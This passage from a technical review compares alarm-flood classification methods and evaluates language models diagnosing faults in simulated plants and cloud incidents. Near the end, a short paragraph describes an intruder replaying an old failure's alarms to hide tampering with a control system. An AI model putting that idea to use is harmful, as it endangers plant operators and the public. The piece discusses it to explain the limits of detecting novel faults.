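The highest value is 3, from lining up B-C-D with B-A-D, which gives two matches and one mismatch (2 − 1 + 2). The second past flood scores 2, for the single match on B. Dividing each score by the highest score the shorter flood could have reached gives 3/8 and 2/6, which are almost equal. These scores barely show the preference that was clear in the Jaccard similarities, because the alignment counts A as a mismatch although both floods contain it.

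The Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which Parvez compares with Smith-Waterman, aligns the two sequences from end to end. With the same scores, it gives the first past flood only 1 point because it also penalizes the unmatched A at the beginning and the unmatched G at the end. This is a drawback during a live flood, because the new sequence is still incomplete and lacks the alarms at the end of the old one.

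Manca and Fay describe a modified Smith-Waterman algorithm, published by Cheng, Izadi and Chen in 2013, that tolerates swapped alarms if they are close in time. One way to do this is to replace the fixed scores for match and mismatch with a sliding one:

s = 3w − 1, with w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the time between the two swapped alarms, and σ sets how much delay the program tolerates. If d is zero, w is 1 and the pair scores 2, like a match. If d is large, w is close to 0 and the pair scores about −1, like a mismatch. For example, if B sounded five seconds before A in the new flood and σ is ten seconds, w is 0.88. Lining up the old A with the new B then scores 1.65, and so does lining up the old B with the new A. Skipping C subtracts 1 and matching D adds 2, so the total is 4.3 instead of 3. If A and B had sounded a minute apart, w would be almost zero and the total would fall back to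 3.

Engineers have to choose σ to suit the speed of the process, because too large a value also hides the real order of alarms. The algorithm still penalises alarms that appear in only one of the floods, and Manca and Fay note that this makes it less tolerant of irrelevant alarms.

### Giving rare alarms more weight

The methods so far treat every alarm alike, but some alarms accompany almost every upset in a unit and therefore say little about the cause. Search engines have the same problem with common words. Their standard remedy, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), also works on alarms. The weight of alarm k in a flood is:

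weight = (times k sounded in this flood) × log(N / nₖ)

N is the number of past floods, and nₖ is the number of them that contain alarm k. In the example, B occurs in both past floods, so its weight is log(2/2), or zero. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two floods' lists of weights. With B weighted at zero, the new flood's similarity to B-E-F is zero, and its similarity to A-B-C-D is 0.82. In a log of 100 floods, an alarm that occurs in 80 would have a weight of 0.22 each time it sounded, and one that occurs in five would have a weight of 3.0.

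G doesn't occur in any past flood, so the formula would divide by zero, and a simple program leaves G out. That discards what may be the best evidence that something new has happened. TF-IDF also gives a high weight to rare alarms that are irrelevant, such as a door switch in another building that happens to trip during one flood. Counting repeats causes trouble too, because the same fault can set off an alarm twice on one occasion and ten times on another.

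Some methods give more weight to early alarms because these are often closest to the root cause. In exponentially attenuated component analysis, an alarm that first sounds t minutes into the flood gets the weight exp(−λt). Seyed Alinezhad sets λ to one divided by the median length of the past floods, so an alarm that first sounds after that length of time has a weight of 0.37. However, a tight limit on a sensor far from the root cause can make the alarm for a consequence sound first, like the temperature alarm in the cooling-water example.

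### How CASIM works

Manca and Fay's method, CASIM (convolutional kernel-based alarm subsequence identification method), uses alarm series. It measures many simple features of each flood, and a classifier learns which of them distinguish the classes.

The program first adds zeros to the end of shorter floods until all have the same length. It then makes a second version of each series that records only changes, with 1 when an alarm comes on, −1 when it clears and 0 otherwise.

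A kernel is a short row of weights that the program slides along a series. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds the results. Every kernel in CASIM has nine weights, three equal to 2 and six equal to −1. For an alarm sampled once a minute, the kernel 2, 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 gives a sum of 6 if the alarm was on for only the first three of nine minutes, −3 if it was on for only the last three, and 0 if it was on throughout, because the weights cancel out. This kernel therefore responds to an alarm that comes early and then clears, and other arrangements of the weights respond to other patterns.

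The program also spreads the weights out. The kernel covers nine minutes with a spacing of one sample and 65 minutes with a spacing of eight, so the same kernel can pick up both fast and slow patterns. Each kernel adds up the results for one to nine randomly chosen alarms, so it can respond to combinations, such as a pressure alarm that starts as a flow alarm clears.

Sliding a kernel along a flood produces a row of sums, and CASIM adds a constant to each. It then reduces the row to four numbers: the share of values that are positive, their average size, their average position in time and the length of their longest unbroken run. With its standard settings, CASIM applies 84 kernels to two versions of each series, which gives 84 × 2 × 4 = 672 features per flood.

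A ridge regression classifier then calculates a weighted sum of these features for each class. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which helps keep the classifier from fitting a handful of training floods too closely. A fitted S-shaped curve then converts the sums into probabilities. Because the choice of alarms is random, CASIM repeats the whole process ten times and averages the probabilities.

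Finally, CASIM checks whether the flood looks new. It compares the flood's probabilities for all known classes, and the gap between the two highest, with the same numbers for past floods that it classified correctly. If the flood lies unusually far from its ten nearest neighbours among these past floods, CASIM gives it a high outlier probability. If that probability exceeds a chosen threshold, CASIM reports a novel flood instead of a class.

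It is hard to see why CASIM gave a particular answer, as Manca and Fay acknowledge. An alignment program can show the operator two lists of alarms side by side, with lines between the matches, whereas CASIM's answer comes from 672 numbers, each of which may combine up to nine alarms.

### A test on 310 simulated floods

Manca and Fay compared CASIM with four older methods on the public Tennessee Eastman alarm data. The data come from 100 simulation runs with 300 abnormal situations, each caused by one or more of eight disturbances. The situations cover 29 variations in the size, length and combination of the disturbances. The plant's 170 alarm limits produced 7,343 alarms, and 76 different alarms sounded at least once.

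One program split the record into 310 floods, and another sorted them into 14 classes of 3 to 48 floods each. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the floods into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. They repeated this 14 times, each time leaving a different class out of the training data, for a total of 70 tests.

The true positive rate is the share of floods from known classes that receive the right class. Manca and Fay calculated it for each class separately and then took the average, so a class of 3 floods counts as much as a class of 48. These are the median results for complete floods, before any check for novelty:

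| Method | What it compares | Median true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CASIM | On-off series, many features | 1.000 |
| Weighted dissimilarity index | Set of alarms, with a template for each class | 0.923 |
| Exponentially attenuated components | Sequence, with early alarms weighted more | 0.871 |
| Alarm coactivation matrix | Series, by which alarms were on together | 0.796 |
| Modified bag-of-words | Sequence, with TF-IDF and time weights | 0.769 |

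A median of 1.000 means that CASIM made no mistakes in at least half of the tests. Its results varied by 0.083, so the worst test was above 0.9. With one class left out, 13 known classes remain, and a program that got one entirely wrong and the other 12 entirely right would score 0.923.

The runner-up is also one of the simplest methods. Its template for each class contains the alarms that occurred in at least half of that class's floods, and it ignores their order. Both sequence-based methods did worse. In these data, floods with the same cause often differ in the order of their alarms, so a method that relies on order learns many accidental details. The bag-of-words method came last, probably because it counts repeats and the number of repeats varied widely within a class. The comparison did not include Smith-Waterman alignment.

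Tamascelli, Mohan Rao and colleagues (2023) also used the same simulation in *Online Classification of Alarm Floods Using a Word2vec Algorithm*. For each fault, they trained a word2vec model, which learns which words tend to occur near each other, on the fault's alarms. Each model predicts which alarms should accompany those in the new flood, and the method picks the fault whose model predicts best. They report relatively high accuracy for most faults.

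### Why 1.000 is an upper bound

CASIM's score shows what the method can do under very good conditions. The simulated alarm system follows the design guidance in industry standards, and its filters remove all chattering and very brief alarms. No operator intervenes during an upset, and nobody modifies the plant between the training and test floods. A real log contains all of these complications, and its floods have more than eight possible causes.

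The classes also favour CASIM. The researchers knew which disturbance they had switched on, but the 14 classes came from CASTLE, a clustering program that grouped the floods by their alarms. Both CASTLE and CASIM use convolutional kernels, which gives CASIM an advantage over classifiers that measure floods differently. An independent test would use classes that engineers had defined from the causes alone.

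There are more classes than disturbances, so a method can choose the wrong class and still identify the right root cause. The set-based method often confused floods that had the same root cause but spread at different speeds. The experiment counts these as errors, although an operator would still have learned the right cause. CASIM's few mistakes were between different combinations of similar disturbances, which could send an operator to the wrong place. The gap between the two methods might therefore have been smaller if the test had scored root causes instead of classes.

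Many of the 310 cases are also slower than the floods that overwhelm operators. The cases average about 24 alarms each, and Manca and Fay, who describe the alarm rates as relatively low, followed some cases for seven hours. The results in the table are for complete floods, but by the end of a flood the operator no longer needs much help. With only the first ten minutes of alarms, the better methods had a median of about 0.65, and none of the methods separated known from novel floods perfectly.

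### Results from a real plant

In *Online Alarm Flood Classification Using Alarm Coactivations*, a 2018 conference paper, Lucke, Chioua and colleagues tested their coactivation method using 382 days of alarms from an offshore plant that separates oil, gas and water. They limited the study to process alarms and shutdown events, which left 1,473 different alarms, and lowered the flood threshold to eight alarms in ten minutes to make up for the ones they had removed. This gave 926 floods, but only 81 belonged to the five types they selected as classes, each of which recurred more than five times.

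For every pair of alarms, the method divides the time both were on by the time at least one was on. This is the Jaccard similarity again, applied to time instead of lists of alarms. The program also tries shifting one alarm in time relative to the other. With 1,473 alarms, each flood becomes a list of more than a million numbers, most of them zero. A support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest margin between classes, then separates the five types. Once trained, it takes about 1.5 milliseconds to classify a flood.

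The researchers trained the program on a random half of the 81 floods, tested it on the other half and repeated this 50 times. It identified the right type in 92.2% of cases, compared with 91.2% for the modified Smith-Waterman algorithm and 90.7% for the coactivation method with a nearest-neighbour rule. Each test had about 40 floods, so these differences amount to less than one flood per test and are no reason to prefer one method over another on accuracy.

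The coactivation method did better in the offshore test than in the simulation, where its median was 0.796. The two results are not directly comparable, because the offshore test had five classes instead of 13 and the researchers had chosen those five because they recurred. The number and choice of classes may matter as much as whether the plant is real or simulated.

Two floods that Lucke and colleagues print in full show how much floods of the same type can differ. Both begin with low flow at a pump that returns used water to the wells. Two pumps then trip, and the level in the drum upstream rises. One flood contains 21 different alarms and the other 26, and 18 appear in both, so their Jaccard similarity is 18/29, or 0.62. This is about the same as the better match in the example with letters. In the first flood, eight alarms arrive within three seconds, in a slightly different order than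 in the second. If the alarm data were sampled once a minute, all eight would appear to start together.

The lists also contain stray entries at the start. A temperature alarm precedes the first pump alarm by 12 minutes in one flood, and a different temperature alarm precedes it by 49 minutes in the other. A method that weights early alarms more heavily would measure time from these entries. With the setting Manca and Fay used for the simulated plant (λ = 0.0667 per minute), the first pump alarm would have a weight of 0.44 in one flood and 0.04 in the other, although it marks the same event in both.

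Operators later found that a change in the type of fuel for the pumps had caused these floods. In another of the five flood types, a pump tripped because its initial inlet pressure was too low. An operator could act on either explanation, but neither appears in the alarm list.

### How often the log contains a match

The offshore study also measured how often the programs matched a flood to one of the five types when it belonged to none of them. At a balanced threshold, the modified Smith-Waterman algorithm missed 7.7% of the floods that belonged to one of the types and wrongly accepted 7.5% of the others. The plant had ten times as many of the others, so applying these rates to all 926 floods would give about 75 correct detections and 63 false ones. Nearly half of the suggestions would point to a past event of a different kind, even before counting confusion among the five types.

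With a stricter threshold, the same algorithm wrongly accepted only 0.5% of the other floods but missed 46.1% of the recurring ones. Across the year, that would be about 44 correct detections and four false ones. Lucke and colleagues consider the strict setting unsuitable for industry because floods of the same type vary too much. But an operator under pressure may well find 48 suggestions, 44 of them right, more useful than 138 suggestions with 75 right. The coactivation method does not offer this option because it missed 82% of the recurring floods at its strict setting.

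Even a perfect program could not have helped with 845 of the 926 floods (91%), because they did not belong to any of the five types. Some of them may have had a single earlier counterpart that a nearest-neighbour search could find, but the researchers didn't test this. The share of floods that such a system can help with will differ from plant to plant. A prospective buyer can estimate it by counting how many of last year's floods resembled an earlier one with a known cause.

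Some equipment produces too few alarms for matching to work. Xiao and colleagues studied real records from a group of machines that handle computer chips during testing, and a week of those records contained only 97 alarms.

Random splits also hide the effect of time. In the offshore study, a program could train on floods from December and be tested on one from the previous March. In service, it could learn only from past floods, and the plant would keep changing. A fairer test would train on floods from the first part of the year and test on the rest, although with 81 floods in five classes there would be little data for either.

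More public data would help. Manca's *Nuclear Power Plant Alarm Dataset*, last updated in April 2024, contains alarms from a simulated nuclear power station, with alarm limits that balance false alarms against missed ones. Researchers can use it to check whether a method that works on the simulated chemical plant also works on a different process, though the data is still simulated. *MATERO-RCA* (2026) searches for a small set of variables that could have started the event, rather than for a matching flood. It allows for several root causes at once and tests each candidate by estimating whether the alarms would have cleared if those variables had behaved differently.

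## Suggestions written by language models

A classifier can only return a class from its list, and the operator reads the text an engineer stored with that class. A language model writes the text itself and can name a cause that nobody has entered in the log, combine the alarm list with a passage from a manual, and give reasons for preferring one cause to another. Its explanation can be just as convincing when the plant doesn't have the fault it describes.

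### From an alarm list to a written answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It builds an answer by choosing one token after another. If x is the input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

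These probabilities describe which words are likely to follow the input, so an answer can be very probable as text and still be wrong about the pump.

The model has no connection to the plant, so other software assembles its input, called the prompt. A typical prompt contains instructions, the active alarms with their times, recent measurement trends, and past cases or procedures that a search program found. The instructions are usually to name a likely cause, give the evidence for it, and suggest an action.

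Trends can improve a language model's suggestions because they include changes that have not triggered an alarm. In the earlier example of the clogged strainer, the cooling-water flow has already fallen a lot when the pressure alarm sounds, but it has not reached its own alarm limit, so the alarm log does not show the fall. A model with the flow trend in its prompt could write that the cooling water is probably restricted, cite the steady fall as evidence and suggest starting the standby pump.

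*Integration of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge Access* (2026) describes a planned system for the control room of the ELBE particle accelerator. The software would search logbook entries and event records, filter them by subsystem and time, and pass the best matches to a language model. The model would write a short summary, list suspected causes and suggest checks, citing each record it used. The paper reports no test results, but its design is typical of such systems.

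### Retrieval, fine-tuning and reasoning without a log

Designers can supply knowledge about a plant's faults in three ways, and many systems combine them.

Retrieval puts relevant documents in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. A program splits the documents into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It also converts the description of the current upset into an embedding, then uses cosine similarity, as TF-IDF matching does, to pick the closest passages. Engineers can add a flood to the collection the morning after it happens. A survey of language models in IT operations by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) lists the ability to use new knowledge, often without retraining, among the models' main advantages.

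Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Engineers turn past floods into pairs of questions and answers and continue the training on them. Changing every weight in a large model is expensive, so a common method, low-rank adaptation, freezes each table of weights W and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the correction contains only 128,000 numbers. The fine-tuned model can answer without retrieving records of past floods, but users can't trace an answer to a particular past flood, and the model has no information about floods that occurred after its training. It is as prone to learning wrong labels as a classifier is.

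In reasoning without a log, the model works from a prompt describing the plant's vessels, controllers, limits and normal behaviour, and from the general engineering knowledge in its training text. Because this method needs no past floods, it is the most promising of the three for a fault that has never occurred at the plant. But general knowledge alone is not enough. In the simulation by Xiao and colleagues, a language model asked directly about causes missed most of the true links.

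### A real precedent that does not apply

Language models sometimes invent sources. If a model cites a past flood that never happened, the error is fairly easy to catch, because a program can check the log for a flood with that date before showing the answer. This check doesn't catch cases where the model cites a real flood but misapplies it to the current one.

The earlier suggestion based on the flood of 12 March could fail in this way. Suppose a faulty temperature controller did cause that flood, but today's cause is a clogged strainer. A simple search returns the closest reports even when none of them closely matches today's flood, so the March report goes into the prompt and the model cites it. The model gives the correct date, alarms and cause for the March flood, but it wrongly infers that today's flood has the same cause, and the March report contains no evidence for that inference.

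A more useful display would also list the differences between the two cases. For example, the cooling-water flow was steady in March but is falling today. The software can calculate such differences directly from the measurements, without relying on the model.

In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) studied retrieving troubleshooting procedures for operators of complex naval systems built by the Italian company Fincantieri. Their test with ship manuals shows how often precedents mislead when the right one is missing. The company has more than 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures, and many of the procedures share symptoms. For example, if vibration readings disappear from the console, one procedure tells the operator to check a cable and another to replace the sensor.

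The researchers chose 25 sets of symptoms and asked about each in four ways, with exact or vague wording, and with or without naming the manual that contained the answer. The search program passed four passages to a small language model that a company can run on its own computers to keep its manuals private. The researchers then read the answers from the best model, Qwen, and compared them with the correct procedures.

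When the collection contained the procedure and the question was exact and named the manual, 16 of the 25 answers included every step, seven included some and two were wrong (8%). When the researchers removed the procedure but left the description of the symptoms, 13 of the 25 were wrong (52%). Most errors came from reusing a procedure that didn't fit, merging several procedures into one, or giving advice too general to act on. A merged procedure is especially hard to check because each step may come from a real source.

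In the better result, seven of the 16 complete answers also contained extra steps, so only nine of the 25 answers gave the whole procedure and nothing else. The question also named the manual, so an operator would already have to know which one to open. Without the manual's name, 36% of the answers to exact questions and 56% of the answers to vague ones were wrong.

The search was weaker than the written answers. Across all settings, it placed the right passage among its four results for only 41% of exactly worded questions and 19% of vague ones. Some correct answers therefore probably came from passages about similar equipment, and an operator who opened the source would find a procedure for the wrong equipment. Rossi and colleagues still found the sources valuable for filling in missing steps and removing extra ones. They recommend that systems distinguish retrieved text from text the model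 inferred.

The test covered only 25 cases, used small models, and did not have Fincantieri staff judge the answers. A larger model might detect more often that a passage does not fit. But removing the correct procedure raised the number of wrong answers from two to 13, with the model and questions unchanged. If a plant's log does not include the current fault, the model likewise has no correct entry to draw on.

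### Retrieval and fine-tuning on the same questions

*Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) compares retrieval with fine-tuning on 2,667 multiple-choice questions from FailureSensorIQ, a test developed at IBM Research. The questions link faults to sensors in ten kinds of equipment, such as pumps, compressors and transformers, and none involves an alarm flood. A typical question asks which sensor is most relevant to a fault in the rotor windings of an electric motor.

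The researchers trained on a random 80% of the questions and tested on the other 534. Their retrieval method doesn't use a language model. It scores each answer option by its similarity to training examples in which a similar option was right or wrong:

score = (average similarity to right examples) − 0.75 × (average similarity to wrong examples)

They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, and tested it as it was, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning. They also tested every method on altered versions of the questions, with changes such as new wording, reordered options, different labels and extra wrong options.

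| Method | Correct on original questions | Correct on simpler set of altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best retrieval method | 73.4% | 29.2% |
| Language model, unchanged | 55.4% | 15.2% |
| Language model with examples in the prompt | 54.5% | 19.5% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 88.0% | 43.1% |

Fine-tuning gave the best results on both sets, but its accuracy halved on the altered questions. An engineer who knows which sensor reveals a winding fault can still answer when the question is reworded. The fine-tuned model had probably learned, in large part, the phrasing and recurring answers of this test. A random split can put questions about the same fault in the same machine in both the training and test sets, so a model that learns these patterns can score well.

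Retrieval fell to 29.2%, which is close to guessing. Picking options at random would give about 27% on the original questions, though the chance level may be different for the altered ones. Changing the order of the options can't explain the fall, because retrieval scores each option separately.

The comparison supports fine-tuning where future questions will closely resemble past ones. Damarla and Zhu did not test a language model with retrieved cases in its prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how that would perform against a fine-tuned model. The unchanged model's 55.4% is a poor guide to how well much larger current models would answer questions about pumps, because that model has only 7 billion parameters.

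### Diagnosis without a log on a simulated plant

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) is the most direct test of reasoning from a plant description. Alhazmi, who works at the Saudi chemical company SABIC, used the Tennessee Eastman process to test reasoning models, which are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. The models had no training on alarm logs and were given no solved examples. The system acted without an operator, so the study did not test suggestions to people. *OperAItor* (2026) also describes AI agents that operate chemical processes.

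The test had 13 scenarios. In five, the plant's basic controllers could handle the disturbance and the right response was to do nothing. In another five, the plant would reach an interlock and shut down without intervention. The last three were changes of product grade that the basic controllers couldn't follow. Alhazmi ran each scenario with three different patterns of measurement noise, which gave 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours.

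The software called the model when a new alarm sounded and every two hours, up to 12 times per episode. The prompt listed the active alarms, the distance to each safety limit, the time left before reaching it at the present rate of change, recent trends and the state of the controllers. It also contained a forecast of what would happen if nothing changed. The model could test an action on a simulator that had no information about the disturbance. It then returned one action and one diagnosis from a fixed list of twelve, which included a feed composition upset, a loss of feed, a cooling fault, a sticking valve, "unknown" and "none". Another program checked each action before it took effect.

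The main model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, kept the plant within its safety limits in all 39 episodes. The basic controllers alone managed 24 and shut down in all 15 safety-critical episodes. Alhazmi repeated the test with the same model at low effort and with two cheaper models:

| Configuration | Episodes within limits (of 39) | Named the right cause at least once | Cost per episode |
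|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controllers only | 24 | – | – |
| Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 0.846 | $2.32 |
| Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 0.821 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 0.769 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 0.744 | $0.07 |

In the 15 safety-critical episodes, the main model identified the right cause every time. A simple table of rules, such as cutting production when pressure becomes critical, kept the plant within limits equally well but identified the cause in only two of the 15. The rules could keep the plant within limits because Alhazmi had created the basic version of the plant by switching off two existing protective functions, and the permitted actions included turning them back on. Keeping a plant within limits is therefore weak evidence that a system has identified the fault.

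### How much the diagnosis scores show

Alhazmi used a generous measure, counting a diagnosis as correct if any of the model's attempts in an episode was right. A program that picked at random from the twelve diagnoses would name a given cause at least once in 12 attempts about 65% of the time. The model clearly did better than that in the safety-critical episodes, and the rule table scored badly by the same measure. But an operator sees one suggestion at a time and has to decide whether to act on it. Alhazmi reports that accuracy was consistently lower when only the last diagnosis counted, because the models often gave other diagnoses before the right one.

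In one failure, GLM-5.2 correctly identified a composition upset and switched on the right protective function. It later changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that hadn't happened, and its corrections for the supposed loss raised the level in the stripping column until the plant shut down. Under the scoring rule, this episode still counts as a success because the early diagnosis was correct.

The 15 safety-critical episodes also cover only two kinds of fault. Four of the five scenarios involve an imbalance in feed composition, either alone, with a second disturbance, at lower severity or at higher production. The fifth is a loss of feed. The three repetitions of each scenario differ only in measurement noise. A score of 15 out of 15 therefore shows only that the model reliably recognised these two faults, both of which were on its list. "Unknown" always counted as wrong, so a model could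 not gain credit for admitting that the evidence was too weak.

Sonnet-5 failed in one of these episodes when run at low reasoning effort. The feed composition had shifted while the plant was running at high production, but the model diagnosed a sticking valve. It switched on the wrong protective function and made repeated corrections while the real disturbance continued. After 11.6 hours, the level in the stripping column reached its limit and the plant tripped. At high effort, with the same disturbance and noise, the model identified the composition upset, switched on the function that corrects it and cut production in stages. The plant ran for the full 48 hours. These two runs show how a wrong diagnosis can lead to a shutdown, but they are too few to estimate how often extra reasoning prevents one.

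The models also intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no intervention. In 41 of those 42, this did no serious harm. In the other, GLM-5.2 treated a disturbance that would have corrected itself as a compound fault, and its actions drained a vessel until the plant shut down. A system that made suggestions to operators at that rate would advise unnecessary action in most disturbances that needed none.

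The results also depended on what the prompt contained. An earlier version gave the target and the measured product grade but not the difference between them. In all three runs of one grade change, the model took no action and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points from its target. When Alhazmi added the difference to the prompt, the model corrected the grade to within about 0.2 points of the target in every run. The engineers' choice of what to include in the prompt therefore partly determines which problems the model can detect.

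Two features of the test make it easier than working in a real control room. Researchers have written about the Tennessee Eastman process for decades, so the models' training text probably includes papers about its faults and how to control them. No such literature exists about a particular refinery with 30 years of modifications. The simulated upsets were also slow. In one, the first alarm sounded after 2.9 hours and the uncorrected plant tripped at about six hours. Alhazmi's software waited at least 15 minutes between calls to the model, which is longer than the entire 13-minute Shandong upset.

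The study did not compare its results with those of human operators. Its code and scenarios are public, so other researchers can add faults outside the list of twelve and score single diagnoses.

### Incident diagnosis in cloud computing

Operators of large cloud services face a similar problem. One faulty component makes others fail, alerts arrive from many places, and engineers have to find the origin. Cloud operators also publish more about their failures than process plants do. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, written by the engineers who handled the incidents. They removed sentences that revealed the cause, gave language models the title and a summary of the remaining text, and asked them for the root cause.

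The researchers checked by hand the answers that three models gave for 125 of the incidents. Of the 375 answers, 99 (26.4%) were right, but only seven of those matched the engineers' explanation precisely. The models declined to name a cause for lack of evidence in 16 cases and named a wrong cause in the other 260.

In one case that the model got wrong, customers could not attach files to support requests because somebody had changed the configuration of a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model's answer was a failure in the file upload function, probably in a "backend service, API, or database". This mostly restates the symptom and adds a vague cause, like explaining an overheating reactor by "a problem in the cooling system". The answer still scored well on automatic measures of text similarity because it shared many words with the correct one. Accuracy figures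 based on such measures can therefore make a system look much better than it is.

Adding the five most similar past incidents to the prompt improved the suggestions modestly and unevenly. For Azure, one measure of how similar the suggested cause was to the correct one rose from 81.7 to 82.4 out of 100. The past incidents helped more with proposing a remedy than with finding the cause.

Those models had only a short text to work with, and stronger ones now exist. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 90 incidents, giving them the full measurements, logs and records of which service had called which. When the models could choose what to examine, the stronger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, named the right component first in 74–87% of cases. Statistical and causal methods without a language model did so in 6–39%.

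The results suggest that a system that can look up measurements has a large advantage over one that reads only a description of the symptoms. But the gap can't be attributed to better data alone, because the two studies used different incidents, models and tasks, and naming a component from an inventory is easier than explaining what went wrong with it.

Bi and colleagues also tested published systems that make the model follow a fixed investigation procedure. On three mid-range models, these systems scored 16–53%, compared with 65–77% for systems that let the model choose how to investigate. One of the fixed-procedure systems selects a standard procedure for the incident, and if that procedure has no step for reading logs, the model does not receive them. In one incident, the decisive evidence was a log message about refused connections, which appeared 43 times before the fault and 609 times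 during it. In a plant, a poorly chosen precedent can similarly exclude decisive evidence if it determines which measurements enter the prompt.

A correct answer can also rest on incomplete evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded every check that eleven models made while diagnosing 754 deliberately created faults. On one of the two test systems, the best model was right in 78% of cases. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without collecting all the evidence for it in 33.1% of cases, or at least two in five of its correct answers. An operator who asked for the evidence behind such an answer would find it incomplete, and could reasonably reject a correct diagnosis.

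### What carries over to plants

The accuracy figures don't carry over from software to plants. In software, the cause is often a recent change that left a record, and engineers can often undo it, but nobody logs when a strainer starts to clog. Cloud systems can also record the path of each request from one service to the next, whereas a piping diagram shows only where a disturbance could have travelled. Bi and colleagues excluded two kinds of incident that plant operators have to deal with: those with several faults, and those in which neither an automatic check nor a language model found evidence of the fault in the data.

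Another difference is that Bi and colleagues allowed up to an hour per incident. Greater reasoning effort took up to seven times as long and changed accuracy by a few percentage points at most. The extra time would rarely be worthwhile in an alarm flood.

The kinds of error are more likely to carry over, because they come from the models and how people use them. Language models diagnosing cloud failures restated symptoms as causes, filled gaps with plausible faults, seldom declined to answer and missed evidence that a chosen procedure left out. Rossi and colleagues found misapplied procedures on ships, and Alhazmi found confident wrong diagnoses on a simulated chemical plant. Plant staff could start testing a language model by running it on their own past floods and checking for these errors.

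### Commercial products

Honeywell and Emerson, two large suppliers of control systems, also market AI assistance for operators. None of the experiments above tested a commercial control-room product, so their results are not evidence for or against any supplier's claims.

A supplier's accuracy figure would mean little without the scoring rule. From the same 25 answers in the ship study, a company could truthfully report 92% (at least partly right), 64% (every step present) or 36% (every step present and nothing added). It could report the accuracy of Alhazmi's main model as 100% for the safety-critical episodes or 84.6% for all episodes, with repeated attempts allowed in both cases.

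A buyer can ask how often the system's first suggestion matched the cause that maintenance staff later confirmed, counting only floods that occurred after the system's training data ended. The supplier should report results for floods without a usable precedent separately, along with how often the system declined to name a cause. Time saved, operator satisfaction and the number of questions answered may be worth knowing, but a system can do well on all three while often naming the wrong cause.

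## Failures that are absent from the log

A novel flood is one whose cause is not among the known classes, the groups of past floods on which engineers trained the suggestion system. The system's only input is the alarms. These don't always show whether the cause is new, because a new failure can set off a familiar list of alarms and a known failure can set off a list that nobody at the plant has seen.

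### What counts as novel

The clearest case is a new fault, such as a leaking pipe at a plant whose log records only stuck valves and faulty gauges. The flood is novel even if a stuck valve would set off the same alarms.

A known fault can look novel in a new operating mode, although it is not novel by this definition. Plants switch modes when they change product or production rate. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) shows that one fault of the Tennessee Eastman process forms two separate clusters when plotted in two operating modes. A program trained on only one of these modes might reject the fault in the other mode or mistake it for a different fault. The researchers' method gives each fault several clusters, and they report that it identified unknown faults better than existing methods on two simulated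 data sets and one from a real process. But their training and test data covered the same modes, so the experiments don't show what happens in a mode missing from the training data.

Two known faults can also occur together, such as a clogged strainer during a feed surge. The log may contain each fault but not the combination, and the remedy for one may make the other worse. It makes sense to treat the combination as novel unless it has its own class. No log will contain every combination, since 20 faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

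A faulty sensor can have its own class, like any other root cause. A sensor fault is harder to handle when it coincides with another fault, as at Milford Haven, because the program then compares a partly false record with the log.

Falsified data is the hardest case. An intruder with access to the control system could replay the alarms of an old pump failure while tampering with something else. The flood would match a known class perfectly, so comparing it with the log could not reveal the new cause. The operator would need independent evidence, such as a reading from a field gauge that isn't connected to the network.

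Finally, the plant may have been modified since the system was trained. A fault that has occurred before may now set off different alarms, need a different remedy, or both.

### Why a wrong cause can come with high confidence

A closed-set classifier assigns every alarm flood to a known class, even if the flood resembles none of the training examples. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Managing the unknown*, a survey of open-set classification, that such classifiers have to do this with any unknown case and often do it with high confidence.

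Many classifiers calculate a score o for each class and convert the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(oₖ) / [exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … + exp(oₙ)]

The probabilities always add up to 1, so a high pₖ means that class k fits much better than the other classes on the list, though it may still fit badly.

Suppose the known classes are a controller fault, a feed surge and a pump failure, and the classifier gives them scores of 4, 1 and 0 for the alarms from a leaking pipe. It reports a controller fault with a probability of 94%. Now suppose a larger leak sets off every alarm twice as often, which makes the flood even less like the training examples. If the scores are weighted sums of alarm counts, they double to 8, 2 and 0, and the probability of a controller fault rises to 99.7%.

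Bayesian networks have the same weakness. In the example with the overheated reactor, the two-to-one odds for a cooling failure were based on the assumption that only a cooling failure or a feed surge could be responsible. Good calibration on known floods doesn't remove the problem. *Addressing Uncertainty in Online Alarm Flood Classification Using Conformal Prediction* (Manca, Kunze and Fay, 2024) studies prediction sets, which are short lists of candidates, for alarm floods. These don't remove the problem either, because a list drawn from the known classes can't contain a new cause.

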